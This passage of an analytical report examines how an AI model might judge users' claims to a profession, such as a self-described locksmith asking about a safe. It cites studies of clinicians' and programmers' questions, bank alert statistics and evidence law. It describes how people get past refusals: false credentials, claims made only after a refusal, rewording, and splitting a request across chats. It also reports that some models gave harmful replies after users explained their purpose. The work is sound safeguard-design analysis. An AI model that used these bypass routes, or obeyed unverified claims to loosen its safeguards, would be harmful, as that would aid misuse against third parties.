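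- A locksmith who did ask a chatbot would ask about the job in front of them, not about locks in general.
- So this person probably isn't a locksmith.

The conclusion also depends on false claimants asking such questions more often than locksmiths do. Research on what professionals ask casts doubt on all three premises.

### What doctors look up

*Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 1999) reports 1,101 questions that doctors had between patients, which researchers recorded in the clinics of 103 Iowa family doctors in 1996 and 1997. "What is the dose of drug X?" was one of the three most common types, and the only one whose answer the doctors routinely looked up. A doctor who has prescribed a drug for years may still check the dose, because a wrong dose could hurt someone.

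*A taxonomy of generic clinical questions* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2000) added 295 questions from doctors in Oregon to an existing set. The most common type in the combined set, at 11%, was "What is the drug of choice for condition x?" *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (Del Fiol, Workman and Gorman, 2014) pooled 11 studies with 7,012 questions. Clinicians raised 0.57 questions per patient and tried to answer about half of them. At that rate, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day has about 11 questions and tries to answer about six.

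These counts show that not knowing is a normal part of the job. They don't show how many of the questions were elementary, since the best drug for a common condition may depend on the state of a patient's kidneys. Outsiders may underestimate how often doctors don't know something, because doctors hide it. A letter that told the Iowa participants about the study said that doctors normally "spend the day trying to convince our patients and our nurses" of their competence, which they don't need to do with a chatbot.

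Doctors may ask fewer basic questions when colleagues can see them. *Role of professional networks on social media in addressing clinical questions* (Albarqouni, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) examined 204 clinical questions from a Facebook group that admits only verified general practitioners in Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 15% were textbook questions such as "what is this disease?", and the rest concerned a patient or a decision.

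The share looks higher on MedArena, a website where clinicians put a question to two AI models and choose the better answer. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of the questions from its 357 clinicians asked for medical facts or evidence. Questions about treatment could be just as basic, such as "How is moderate asthma treated?" and "What is the intubating dose for propofol?", a dose any anaesthetist would know. Of the users, 62% had been licensed for at least five years.

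The two sets of researchers sorted questions differently, so the gap between 15% and a third is only suggestive. Some MedArena users were probably testing the models with questions they could already answer. The site also checks American credentials but not foreign ones.

### Programmers who look up what they know

The Iowa doctors relied mostly on books and colleagues, and half of their searches took a minute or less. A chatbot is now at least as fast, so it makes less sense than it once did to assume that a professional would look elsewhere.

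Programmers were using the web as a memory aid long before chatbots. In *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming* (2009), Brandt, Guo and colleagues watched 20 proficient programmers build a chat room. The programmers were students with an average of 8.3 years of programming experience, though little of it was professional. They went online an average of 18 times each in a session of a little over two hours. Some visits lasted only seconds, as when someone checked how to write a "foreach" loop, a basic instruction they knew well. According to Brandt and colleagues, the programmers thought such details were not worth remembering.

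Beginners make the same searches. *Novice programmers strategies for online resource use* (2023) found that beginners looked up basic commands they had already learned, because searching seemed easier than memorising. If experts and beginners both look up the loop, the search is weak evidence of which of them is typing.

Programmers also ask AI models basic questions. In *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (2025), one programmer reports asking why some numbers in a program end in "f", an elementary point of notation. *What Developers Ask to ChatGPT in GitHub Pull Requests?* (2025) found that developers who wanted a technical explanation commonly asked "what is" questions about concepts.

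### Questions without a visible task

Every question in the Iowa study arose from the care of a particular patient, but many, such as "What's the dose of metformin?", mention neither the patient nor what the doctor was trying to do. MedArena's users left out even more. One typed only "bipolar 8", and another "Fgfr3 inactivation disease". MedArena asks users not to enter identifiable patient information, and a careful clinician might leave it out anyway.

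Practitioners may describe a task the way a customer would. *Programming by Chat* (2026) covers 11,579 sessions in which developers worked with an AI coding assistant. The developers reported a failure in 24% of their messages. They described the symptom more often than they pasted in the error log, and left the assistant to work out the cause. Similarly, either a locksmith or the safe's owner could write "dial turns, door won't open."

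### How much of a professional's chat fits the profession

Much of what professionals ask AI models has little to do with their speciality. In *Physician Use of Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2025) classified 106,942 queries from 989 physicians in China. Only 12% concerned clinical practice. Another 60% concerned research, mostly writing, translation or data analysis.

In the largest comparison, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) compared more than 800,000 work messages from American ChatGPT users in eight occupation groups with the tasks that a US government database lists for each sender's occupation. It classed 61.5% of the messages as generic, such as help with an email. Of the rest, 43.5% involved tasks from another occupation. The figure was 56% among legal workers and 75% among designers. Users stated their own occupations, but they did so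 on business accounts, where they had little reason to lie.

In the published figures, marketing tasks made up about 21.5% of marketers' messages and 8.9% of other workers' messages. A marketer's message is therefore about 2.4 times as likely to involve marketing as another worker's, which gives a rough likelihood ratio for fit.

Even that modest ratio is too high for credential claims, because the other workers in the sample weren't pretending to be marketers. A false claimant usually starts with the question and picks a profession to suit it. Someone who wants to open a safe claims to be a locksmith, not a florist. Good fit should therefore be about as common among false claimants as among genuine practitioners, and it deserves almost no weight. Poor fit can even support a claim. If a self-described locksmith asks for help with a VAT return, the claim is probably true, because lying about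 the trade would gain them nothing. (A request that fits the job but asks for more than the job needs raises different problems.)

### Innocent reasons for an odd question

The person may be new to the profession. Doctors in Iowa had 1.7 fewer questions per ten hours of observation for every additional ten years of age. Among the Chinese physicians, those aged 25 or under asked a larger share of clinical questions than those over 40.

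Experienced people also work outside their speciality. Of the 20 proficient programmers in Brandt and colleagues' study, 13 rated themselves novices in at least one of the technologies that the task required. *What are the primary care physicians and cardiologists talking about?* describes a telemedicine service in Rio de Janeiro through which primary care doctors send questions to cardiologists. A locksmith who has spent 20 years on car doors might likewise know little about opening safes.

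Others know the answer but need it in a different form. MedArena's clinicians asked for a teaching session on the brainstem and for a way to explain levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, to a patient. A master locksmith writing notes for an apprentice might ask a chatbot what a relocker does just to see how it words the answer. Some people ask on behalf of a colleague. For example, the person who answers the phone at a locksmith's shop may pass on a question from someone out on a job and garble it slightly.

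### Basic questions and mistaken ones

A mistaken question assumes something false, whereas a basic one shows that the asker lacks some knowledge. For example, a self-described nurse might ask how many insulin tablets to give a patient. The question has no answer because patients inject insulin or, less often, inhale it.

None of the innocent reasons for asking a basic question explains this one very well. Nurses can work for years with gaps in their knowledge, such as a forgotten dose, because they can easily look up the answer. But a nurse who believed in insulin tablets would soon discover the error on finding none in the drug cupboard.

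A mistake that the job would have corrected is stronger evidence against a claimed profession than a basic question is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of genuine practitioners and 45% of false claimants ask something basic, while 1% of practitioners and 10% of false claimants make such a mistake. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.67 for a basic question and 0.1 for a mistake. If the initial probability that a self-described locksmith is genuine is 60%, a basic question lowers it to 50% and a mistake lowers it to 13%. But 90% of false claimants make no such mistake, so its absence raises the probability only to 62%.

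Competent people also ask mistaken questions. Several programmers in Brandt and colleagues' study searched for "javascript thread", although JavaScript had no threads (a way of running several tasks at once). They knew threads from other languages and assumed JavaScript had them too. A complete outsider wouldn't have known to expect threads, so this mistake is, if anything, a sign of experience. A practitioner testing a model may also include a false assumption on purpose, to see whether the model points it out.

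Differences between countries can make a correct question look mistaken. One of the general practitioners in Albarqouni and colleagues' sample asked what to try for a stomach infection after "Nexium Hp7" had failed. In Australia, Nexium Hp7 is a pack that combines a drug that reduces stomach acid with two antibiotics. Many readers know Nexium only as the acid reducer, and might conclude that the doctor had tried to cure an infection with an antacid. England doesn't license locksmiths, but a Texan might distrust an English locksmith who admits to having no licence.

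Before a model treats a question as mistaken, it should be able to name the false assumption and consider whether that assumption would be true somewhere else.

### Two versions of the locksmith's message

Two messages are about the same model of safe. One reads, "I'm a locksmith. How do you open this safe without the combination?" The other reads, "I'm a locksmith. Customer inherited this safe and never had the combination. Dial turns freely, and she wants to keep using it. What would you try first?"

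The second sounds more like a person at work, and it resembles the questions that verified doctors ask each other. It also contains details that have to be consistent with each other and with the safe, so someone who doesn't know the trade has more chances to make a mistake. It matters to a locksmith that the customer wants to keep the safe, because that rules out methods that would ruin it.

But a burglar can invent a customer in ten seconds, and a locksmith who is reading up before a job might well send the shorter message. If 60% of locksmiths and 45% of false claimants describe a job (again, invented numbers), the description has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, and its absence has a ratio of 0.73. (The earlier odds of 3:2 already include the mention of a customer.)

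In the longer message, the user also claims that the safe's owner wants it open. This makes the purpose appear harmless, but it is as unverified as the user's claim to be a locksmith. The extra detail does improve the answer, because the model can address a particular fault instead of giving all the information it has about the safe.

### What the evaluator doesn't know about the trade

Judging that no locksmith would ask a question requires knowing what locksmiths ask, and most of a model's information about locksmiths comes from text. Texts about a trade describe its practice unevenly. Ely and colleagues noted that medical references often explain how to treat heart failure but not how to treat it in a patient whose kidneys are also failing. In the Australian and New Zealand group, 5.4% of the questions were about what other doctors do, such as how many start by recommending a change of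 diet for mild high blood pressure, and textbooks seldom answer such questions.

A model may also have learned what doctors' questions look like from medical exams, which favour a tidy description of a patient followed by a single question. "bipolar 8" doesn't fit that format. Job descriptions also differ from real work, and Chin and Richmond warn that the gap will grow as AI changes who does what.

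People who know a field well still find its questions hard to classify. When 11 coders, most of them doctors, sorted 100 questions into the 64 types in Ely and colleagues' taxonomy, they agreed only 55% of the time. The taxonomy also had gaps when applied to a neighbouring speciality. *Information resource preferences by general pediatricians in office settings* reports two types of question from children's doctors that had no specific match in it.

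Researchers have studied locksmiths far less than they have studied doctors, and locksmiths have reasons to keep some of their methods out of print. So if a locksmith's question seems odd to a model, the reason may be a gap in its training data. Unless the model can point to a specific mistake, it should give the oddness a likelihood ratio close to 1.

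## Requests for more than the stated job needs

*Excess* is the part of a request that the stated task doesn't require. It can accompany a question that suits the claimed profession perfectly. For example, a self-described locksmith who asks how to open a customer's safe might also ask how to keep the neighbours from hearing, which isn't necessary for opening it.

What counts as excess depends on the task as well as the profession. A locksmith opening a safe needs to avoid leaving marks if the customer wants to keep it, but not if she is about to scrap it. A simple test is to remove the extra part of the request and see whether the user could still do the task properly.

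A self-described locksmith's request could go too far in several ways:

- The user wants more detail than the job needs, such as the maker's engineering drawings when the customer has only lost the combination.
- The user asks about a greater quantity. The customer has one safe, but the user wants procedures for the 40 best-selling models.
- The user wants concealment, such as a way to work silently or to hide that anyone has opened the safe.
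- The user names a target. The method depends on the make and model, so a locksmith has no need to say which jeweller owns the safe, still less to ask when that jeweller goes home.
- The user wants to remove a safety step, such as checking that the customer owns the safe.

Some requests to omit a warning or check are innocent. A locksmith may ask the model to leave out the warning about eye protection because he has read it many times. A request to skip the ownership check is more worrying because that check protects someone else.

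### Why excess counts twice

When someone asks for more than the stated job needs, their claim is less likely to be true, and a harmful purpose is more likely even if the claim is true. The earlier invented figures can show both effects. Of 10,000 people who say they are locksmiths and ask about a customer's safe, 6,000 are locksmiths, and 98% of those have a harmless purpose. The other 4,000 are not locksmiths, and 80% of them have a harmless purpose. Suppose that, in both groups, 1% of the people with a harmless purpose and 25% of those with a harmful one also ask about the neighbours.

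| People who claim to be locksmiths | Number | Ask about the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Locksmiths with a harmless purpose | 5,880 | 59 |
| Locksmiths with a harmful purpose | 120 | 30 |
| False claimants with a harmless purpose | 3,200 | 32 |
| False claimants with a harmful purpose | 800 | 200 |

Of the 321 people who ask, 89 are locksmiths, so the probability that the claim is true falls from 60% to 28%. The probability of a harmless purpose falls from 91% to 28%, and the two final figures match only by coincidence.

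Now suppose one of the 321 produces a valid licence. That person is a locksmith, but only 59 of the 89 locksmiths who ask (66%) have a harmless purpose, compared with 98% of locksmiths in general. The model would still have reason to hold back, even though the person told the truth about their profession.

A real locksmith may be planning to burgle customers who leave for Portugal on Friday. If anything in the conversation reveals his plan, it will probably be a question his job doesn't require, such as how long the alarm company takes to respond.

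### Institutions that already judge fit

Sellers, banks and hospitals make similar comparisons. The US Bureau of Industry and Security publishes warning signs for companies that export sensitive goods. One is that "the product's capabilities do not fit the buyer's line of business", and its example is a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Another is an order for enough parts to service 100 military items when the exporter knows the destination country has only two.

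BIS lets exporters rely on what a customer tells them if there are no warning signs. If there is a warning sign, exporters must look into it, and they may go ahead if they find a good explanation. BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what a product is for.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers chemicals that people could use to make explosives. Before selling the restricted ones to a professional, a seller must ask for proof of identity, the customer's trade and the intended use. The seller must then assess whether that use is "consistent with the trade, business or profession of the prospective customer". Sellers must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, and one listed sign is an order in "quantities, combinations or concentrations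 uncommon for legitimate use". In the preamble, the European Union adds that sellers shouldn't supply professionals whose field tends not to use the substance, so a seller may have to refuse a buyer who has stated their profession truthfully.

US bank examiners work from a list in *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"*, guidance from FFIEC, a council of financial regulators. One sign of possible terrorist financing is a customer's stated occupation that is "not commensurate with the type or level of activity". One sign of possible money laundering is a business buying goods that don't match its stated line of work. FFIEC cautions that a red flag is "not by itself evidence of criminal activity". As this report uses the word, a red flag can be evidence, but it is seldom conclusive.

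US hospitals and other holders of health records must generally limit disclosures to the "minimum necessary to accomplish the intended purpose", according to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department (HHS). They may rely on certain requesters' judgement of what that minimum is, including public officials and researchers with documents from a review board, but they can always decide for themselves.

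HHS exempts requests from health care providers who are treating a patient, presumably because a doctor can't know in advance which old test result will matter. A locksmith facing an unfamiliar safe may have a similar reason to ask broad questions.

### How often the alarms are false

Banks search for mismatches and other suspicious patterns in large numbers of transactions, and most of their alerts don't result in a report to the authorities. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 11 banks for a September 2020 report. One of them reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and sent nine reports to the authorities, or about 0.1% of the alerts. GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent banks in general.

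The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) covers 19 larger banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports, or about 4%. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that law enforcement followed up on roughly one alert in 600, but this is only a rough guide because the second figure is a median. The institute is a trade group whose members have an interest in lighter rules, but an independent review, *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), also indicates that few alerts become reports. It puts that share at 2–10%, and the share of alerts that are false positives at roughly 70–95%.

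These figures cover every kind of suspicious pattern, not just activity that doesn't fit an occupation. They also don't measure error exactly, because a bank can dismiss an alert about a real criminal or report a customer who committed no crime.

Redhead thinks the monitoring is biased towards flagging innocent activity. He suggests this is probably because banks look for suspicious patterns in their own data, which is harder than noticing a change in a client's known behaviour. The European rules use the easier comparison for repeat customers. A seller who has verified a professional within the past year needn't do so again unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones. A chatbot can't make that comparison in a fresh conversation because it has no earlier requests from the user.

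Narrower monitoring can do much better. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move money. On live alerts, the share worth acting on rose from 61% under the bank's old rules to over 89%, even though monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. The bank was looking for one kind of behaviour, and its analysts could watch a doubtful account for a few weeks.

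If few users have a harmful purpose, even a model that is good at detecting requests for more than the stated job needs would mostly flag harmless users. Suppose that in a million conversations, someone states a profession and asks for something with a possible harmful use, and that one user in 1,000 has a harmful purpose. If the model detects excess in 50% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, its likelihood ratio for a harmful purpose is 25, far higher than any the evidence on vocabulary supports. It would still flag 19,980 harmless users and only 500 harmful ones, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong. For half of them to be right, the ratio would have to be about 1,000.

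If the model applied the same test only to the question about the safe, about 72% of its flags would be right, because 9.2% of those users have a harmful purpose. A developer should therefore look for excess in the few subjects that attract harmful requests rather than in every chat. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, has similarly proposed letting banks shift resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas and away from "check-the-box" work.

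A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the example with a million conversations, it lowers the odds that the purpose is harmless from 999:1 to 40:1. By the threshold for answering set out earlier, this drop should change the reply if the possible harm is 100 times the benefit, but not if it is 10 times.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. A bank's alert goes to an investigator, who can discard it, whereas a chatbot that suspects a user changes its reply at once. Mistakes can hurt people even when investigators review the alerts. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) found that Dutch banks' reports of unusual transactions rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024. The court also found serious consequences for citizens and businesses and indications of discrimination, while little was known about whether the approach worked. A chatbot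 that judges excess by what a typical job requires could likewise be hardest on people whose work it has the least information about.

### Convenience, unusual jobs and split requests

Honest professionals often ask for more than they need. A locksmith may request 40 procedures at once to avoid asking 40 times. Prices discourage this in a shop. A bakery would have to pay for lasers it can't use, so such an order needs some explanation. Extra paragraphs from a chatbot are free or nearly free, so the detail and quantity requested should be much weaker evidence of dishonesty in a chat than in a shop, and usually almost none. But convenience doesn't explain why a locksmith would ask what the neighbours will hear, or when a particular jeweller goes home.

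Unusual jobs can explain even those requests. A locksmith hired to test a museum's security may need to work at night without setting off the alarm. Another who examines burgled safes for an insurer has to know which methods leave no marks. An exporter given such an explanation can ask for the contract, but a chatbot gets only another statement that it can't check. The explanation should still count as some evidence of honesty, since some burglars won't think of it, but if a model always accepts it, many more will soon start using it.

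A careful burglar can also avoid asking for more than his stated job needs. Unlike imitating trade vocabulary, this makes him give up something he wants, because he doesn't get advice about the neighbours if he doesn't ask for it. But he may still get the procedure, and his restraint makes him look slightly more trustworthy. In the example, a user who asks about the safe but not the neighbours has a 93% chance of having a harmless purpose, compared with 91% for all users who ask about the safe.

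A dishonest user can also split a request across several conversations. Bank customers do something similar when they keep each cash deposit just below the amount that the bank must report. This is called structuring and is a crime in the United States. At one bank in GAO's sample, most reports concerned structuring, and staff spent less than two hours on each. A bank can add up the deposits into an account. But a burglar could ask a model about the safe in one conversation, quiet tools in a second and alarm companies in a third, claiming a different job each time. A model with access to only one of these conversations can't connect the requests. The developer could compare conversations across an account, with some loss of privacy, but the burglar could open another account.

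Fixed rules are especially easy to get around this way. NVB, the Dutch banks' association, acknowledges that rule-based monitoring often produces many false positives and may still miss more complex suspicious behaviour.

### Answering only the part that fits

A model can decide on each part of the request separately, answering what fits the job and leaving out the excess. For the locksmith, it might explain how to open the safe without ruining it, but not how to keep the neighbours from hearing. Advice about noise is worth little to most honest locksmiths. If the harm it could do is 50 times that benefit, the model would need to be 98% sure of a harmless purpose before including it, even if explaining how to open the safe required much less certainty.

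Similarly, when a member of the public applies for a licence to buy a restricted chemical, European Union rules require the authority to consider whether a lower concentration or a different substance would do.

Developers have trained models to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits and penalises unsafe answers by severity. The training focuses on the safety of the answer rather than the user's intent. GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer than OpenAI's earlier model o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was more helpful because it refused less often.

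A partial answer also does less harm than a refusal when an honest person is wrongly suspected. A locksmith who wanted to work quietly because a baby was asleep would miss out on advice about noise but could still open the safe.

But leaving out the excess isn't always enough. In the earlier example, there is only a 28% chance that a user who asks about the neighbours has a harmless purpose. If the model withholds the advice about noise but supplies the procedure, a burglar still gets most of the help he wanted. When the excess is such strong evidence of harm, the model should also reconsider the part of the request that fits the job.

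Sometimes the part of a request that the stated job needs can't be separated from the part that goes beyond it. Advice about noise is easy to leave out of a procedure for opening a safe, but extra detail about the opening itself is more of the same information, and is as useful to a burglar as to a locksmith.

The model also has to decide whether to mention the omission. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users see different kinds of refusal, includes replies that give general information without usable specifics and do not mention that anything was withheld. The study describes this as creating "an illusion of compliance". A locksmith who mistakes such a reply for a complete procedure might damage the safe. Mentioning the omission avoids this, but it also shows a burglar what to ask for again in different words.

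A burglar who gets a trimmed answer may well be able to get the rest by rewording the question. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on sets of prompts that kept the task the same but varied the apparent intent. Some models changed their behaviour after a minor rewording, and some abstract answers were still unsafe. Models also failed to recognise that a request called for limits, or recognised it but didn't keep to the limits as they wrote.

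## Professions mentioned only after a refusal

A user whose request is refused can claim a profession instead of rewording the request. Suppose someone asks how to open a certain type of safe without mentioning their profession. The model gives general advice but declines to explain the procedure, and the user replies, "I'm a locksmith." This is a *late claim*, a credential claim made only after the model has refused.

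When a user mentions a profession only after a refusal, it is natural to suspect that they made it up, since the claim appeared just when it became useful. A burglar who hadn't expected a refusal would also claim a profession only after being refused.

An honest locksmith might also mention his trade only after a refusal. People leave out facts that don't seem to matter, and a locksmith who is used to looking things up in a manual has never had to state his trade to use it. He learns from the model's refusal that his trade matters. Customers at a trade counter don't usually mention their jobs either until the shop assistant asks for a trade card.

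### Late claims and changed stories in numbers

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask about a customer's safe and say at some point that they are locksmiths, and 600 of them are telling the truth. If 40% of the locksmiths and 60% of the false claimants mention the trade only after a refusal, a late claim has a likelihood ratio of 40/60, or about 0.67, and lowers the odds that the user is a locksmith from 3:2 to even.

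Now suppose the user first claimed to be an insurance investigator and claimed to be a locksmith only after the refusal. If 1% of real locksmiths and 15% of false claimants change their claimed profession like this, the likelihood ratio is 1/15. The odds that the user is a locksmith fall from 3:2 to 1:10, a probability of about 9%.

| People who say at some point that they are locksmiths | Locksmiths | False claimants | Share who are locksmiths |
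|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Those who say so before any refusal | 360 | 160 | 69% |
| Those who say so only after a refusal | 240 | 240 | 50% |
| Those who switch from another profession | 6 | 60 | 9% |

Timing is weak evidence because honest people often have a reason to mention their job late. They seldom have a reason to replace one claimed job with another, though some people have two jobs, and sometimes a colleague takes over the keyboard. If 3% of locksmiths switched instead of 1%, the probability would be 23%, which is still low.

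A model should first check whether both statements could be true of the same person. "I'm a locksmith" followed by "I mostly do cars, but I get the odd safe" adds detail without contradiction. A user who claims to be an investigator, then a locksmith, then a police officer, with a refusal before each change, is much harder to believe. If the model applies the ratio for switching professions, it shouldn't also multiply by the ratio for a late claim, because a switch almost always follows a refusal and the ratio for switching already reflects that.

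A late claim may be even weaker evidence of the user's purpose. The film-goer from the earlier example might ask an honest question first and claim a false profession only when the model refuses, while a careful burglar prepares his story in advance. Suppose 85% of false claimants who speak up late have a harmless purpose, compared with 72.5% of those who speak up early, which keeps the overall figure for false claimants at 80%, as before. If 98% of locksmiths are harmless, about 92% of late claimants would have a harmless purpose, compared with 90% of early ones, even though a smaller share of the late claimants would be locksmiths.

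### Statements made before a motive to lie

Courts face a similar problem when a lawyer accuses a witness of making something up. The other side may want to show that the witness said the same thing earlier. American federal courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement used to prove that its content is true. Rule 801(d)(1)(B) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows some earlier statements that match a witness's testimony, including those that rebut a charge of recent fabrication or a recent improper motive.

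The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Tome v. United States* (1995) that such a statement must come before the alleged motive to lie. Prosecutors had charged Matthew Tome with sexually abusing his four-year-old daughter. He had primary custody after a divorce, and the allegations emerged while she was staying with her mother. The defence argued that they were invented so that she would not have to return to him. After the girl testified, six prosecution witnesses described seven statements she had made about the abuse. She had made all of them while living with her mother, when the alleged motive already existed. The trial court admitted the statements and the jury convicted Tome, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment by five votes to four.

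The likelihood ratio helps explain the majority's rule. If a wish to stay with her mother could have led her to testify falsely, it could also have led her to make the same false statements a few weeks or months earlier, so the repetition was little evidence that she was telling the truth. A statement made before the custody dispute would have been much harder to explain as a product of it.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, relied mostly on history and on how trials work. For more than a century, common-law courts had required the statement to precede the motive, and the wording of the rule resembled theirs. The government argued that a judge should be free to admit any statement that was relevant enough. Kennedy answered that the rules exclude hearsay even though it is often relevant. He added that case-by-case weighing would give judges a lot of discretion and leave lawyers unsure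 what evidence to prepare for. It could also shift a trial's emphasis from what witnesses say in court to what they said outside it. He accepted that it can be hard to tell when a motive arose, but saw no evidence that courts had been unable to.

Justice Breyer dissented. According to Oyez's case summary, *Tome v. United States*, he thought the basic issue was relevance, not hearsay, and that the rule did not write the common-law requirement into federal law. A judge could therefore admit a consistent statement made at any time if it helped to establish the truth. For example, someone with a motive to lie may say something without knowing that it will help them.

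Breyer's approach suits a chatbot better than Kennedy's. Kennedy's concerns about predictability and preparation apply to a trial with two sides and a jury. A model doesn't have to either admit or exclude a late claim, so it can give the claim a little weight. But the majority's point about timing still limits that weight. A user who repeats "I really am a locksmith" after three refusals has provided no more evidence than when they first said it, because a burglar would repeat it too.

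### The current rule

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, lists three ways an earlier consistent statement can restore a witness's credibility. It can rebut a charge of fabrication because the witness made it before having a motive to lie, answer a suggestion that the witness has a poor memory, or explain an apparent inconsistency. Until 2014, only a statement of the first kind could also count as proof that its contents were true.

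An amendment that year extended this to statements that restore credibility after an attack on another ground. Kirkpatrick and Mueller (2016) warn that judges and lawyers may misread the amendment as making every consistent statement usable as proof. In their view, it covers only statements that courts could already admit to support the witness. The requirement from *Tome* still applies when the charge is recent fabrication.

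A different clause covers changed stories. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended it in an order of 8 April, and the change takes effect on 1 December 2026. Under the amended clause, a witness's earlier inconsistent statement can count as proof even if the witness didn't make it under oath, as long as the witness testifies and can be cross-examined about it. The committee that drafted the change notes that an admissible statement isn't necessarily enough to prove a case.

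In a chat, the user's first account is usually still visible, so what the user said is not in dispute. The model can ask why the account changed, but it can't check the answer either.

### When a chatbot user's motive begins

Lawyers often disagree about when a motive to lie arose. *Prieto v. United States*, a U.S. Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, describes a dispute in which the defence argued that a witness called Palacios already had a reason to lie when he made an earlier statement that matched his testimony.

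An early claim in a chat has the same problem. A burglar who expects a refusal has a motive to lie before he types anything, so even "I'm a locksmith" in his first message comes after the motive. By the standard in *Tome*, neither an early nor a late claim would do much to answer a charge of fabrication.

A claim to a profession made when nothing depended on it would be stronger evidence than one made after a refusal. If a user asked for help with a locksmith's VAT return in March and asks about a safe in June, a chatbot that remembers both conversations has a claim that was probably made before the user had any motive to lie about safes. A burglar could plant such a claim, but he would have to plan months ahead. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale within one conversation, if the user discussed an invoice for fitting locks before mentioning the safe.

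Market researchers use a similar method against people who lie to qualify for paid surveys. In *Character Misrepresentation by Amazon Turk Workers*, Wessling, Huber and Netzer recommend building a standing panel of participants, continuously collecting information about them and removing those who misrepresent themselves. People have less reason to lie about owning a dog if they are asked before any study needs dog owners.

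### What people do after a refusal

Public collections of real conversations, such as WildChat, could show how often people first mention a profession after a refusal, but not the likelihood ratio, because nobody knows which of those people were telling the truth.

Some users who dislike an answer ask again without explaining why. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives examples, including a user who asked for prompts for designing a phone wallpaper, then sent the same request with only the word "Best" added. That user hadn't been refused, but a refused locksmith might also retype the question and never mention his trade.

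In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people rated 3,840 model replies while imagining that they had a harmless or harmful reason for asking. They reacted worst to a flat refusal. An explanation helped somewhat, particularly by making the model seem more open. A partial answer helped most, and lowered each positive rating, such as satisfaction, less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The assigned reason made almost no difference overall, though in one comparison participants with a harmful reason reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a harmless one. An indignant reply to a refusal is therefore poor evidence of innocence, although the participants may not have felt what someone with a real harmful reason would.

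Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, studied how models respond when users try again. They simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models, using 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course. The model replied two to six times in each conversation, and another model checked how much of the harmless information the user needed appeared in those replies.

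When a user explained their purpose after a refusal, the model's reply covered 16.4 percentage points more of what the user needed than that model's average reply. Replies covered 7.1 points less than average when the user objected to the refusal or reworded the request without adding anything.

Thirteen of the 14 models gave more of the needed information over a whole conversation in which the user explained the purpose later than in a single reply to a user who stated it at the start. The conversations averaged four replies and the early explanations got only one, so this result doesn't show that models treat a late explanation as more credible than an early one.

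The simulated users were all honest, so the study can't show whether an explanation is good evidence of honesty. A dishonest user could type the same sentence about a marketing course. Some models also became much more likely to give harmful replies after an explanation. For Qwen3-Next-80B, 9.4% of first replies were harmful, but 65.0% of conversations with explanations contained a harmful reply. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 7.9% and 12.2%. Conversations that began with a complete refusal ended up about as harmful as the others, so an initial refusal offers little protection if the model complies after the second message.

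### Refusals that name the missing condition

The refusal "I can only explain this to a locksmith" is helpful because an honest locksmith learns from it what to say next, but people who aren't locksmiths learn it too.

Some people lie to qualify for paid research when they know the eligibility condition. HealthDay's *Payments for Research Can Lead to Lies* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers asked nearly 2,300 people whether they had recently had a flu shot. They told one group that the answer didn't affect whether they could take part. They offered other groups $5, $10 or $20, and told them either that only people who had had the shot were eligible or that only people who hadn't were. By comparing the groups, the researchers estimated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of participants lied to qualify, Langkammer reports. Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility* reports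 that offering more money made no difference. This fits the finding by Abeler and colleagues that people lie roughly as much for small gains as for larger ones.

Leaving the condition unstated doesn't fully prevent people from lying to meet it. In four studies of paid online workers, *Lie for a Dime* (2017) found that a substantial number misstated facts about themselves, such as what products they owned, to qualify for a study. Some had been told the condition, but others had inferred it from being turned away earlier. Likewise, a burglar whom a model refuses without explanation can guess that claiming to be a locksmith might have helped.

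False claims do more damage when the required trait is rare. If half of all participants truly met a condition and another 10.5–22.8% lied about it, between 69% and 83% of the claims would still be true. But if only 20 people in 1,000 had the trait and 5% of the other 980 lied, 49 of the 69 people claiming it would be lying. A refusal that names a rare profession is therefore especially risky when many people outside that profession ask the same question. If thousands of curious people ask about a poison and learn from the refusal that only toxicologists can get help, most of those who then claim to be toxicologists may be lying.

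### What happens if models penalise late claims

A developer might train a model to distrust any profession first mentioned after a refusal. People who lie about their profession would soon learn to make the claim in their first message. Someone who had already made a late claim could open a new chat within seconds and make the claim at the start.

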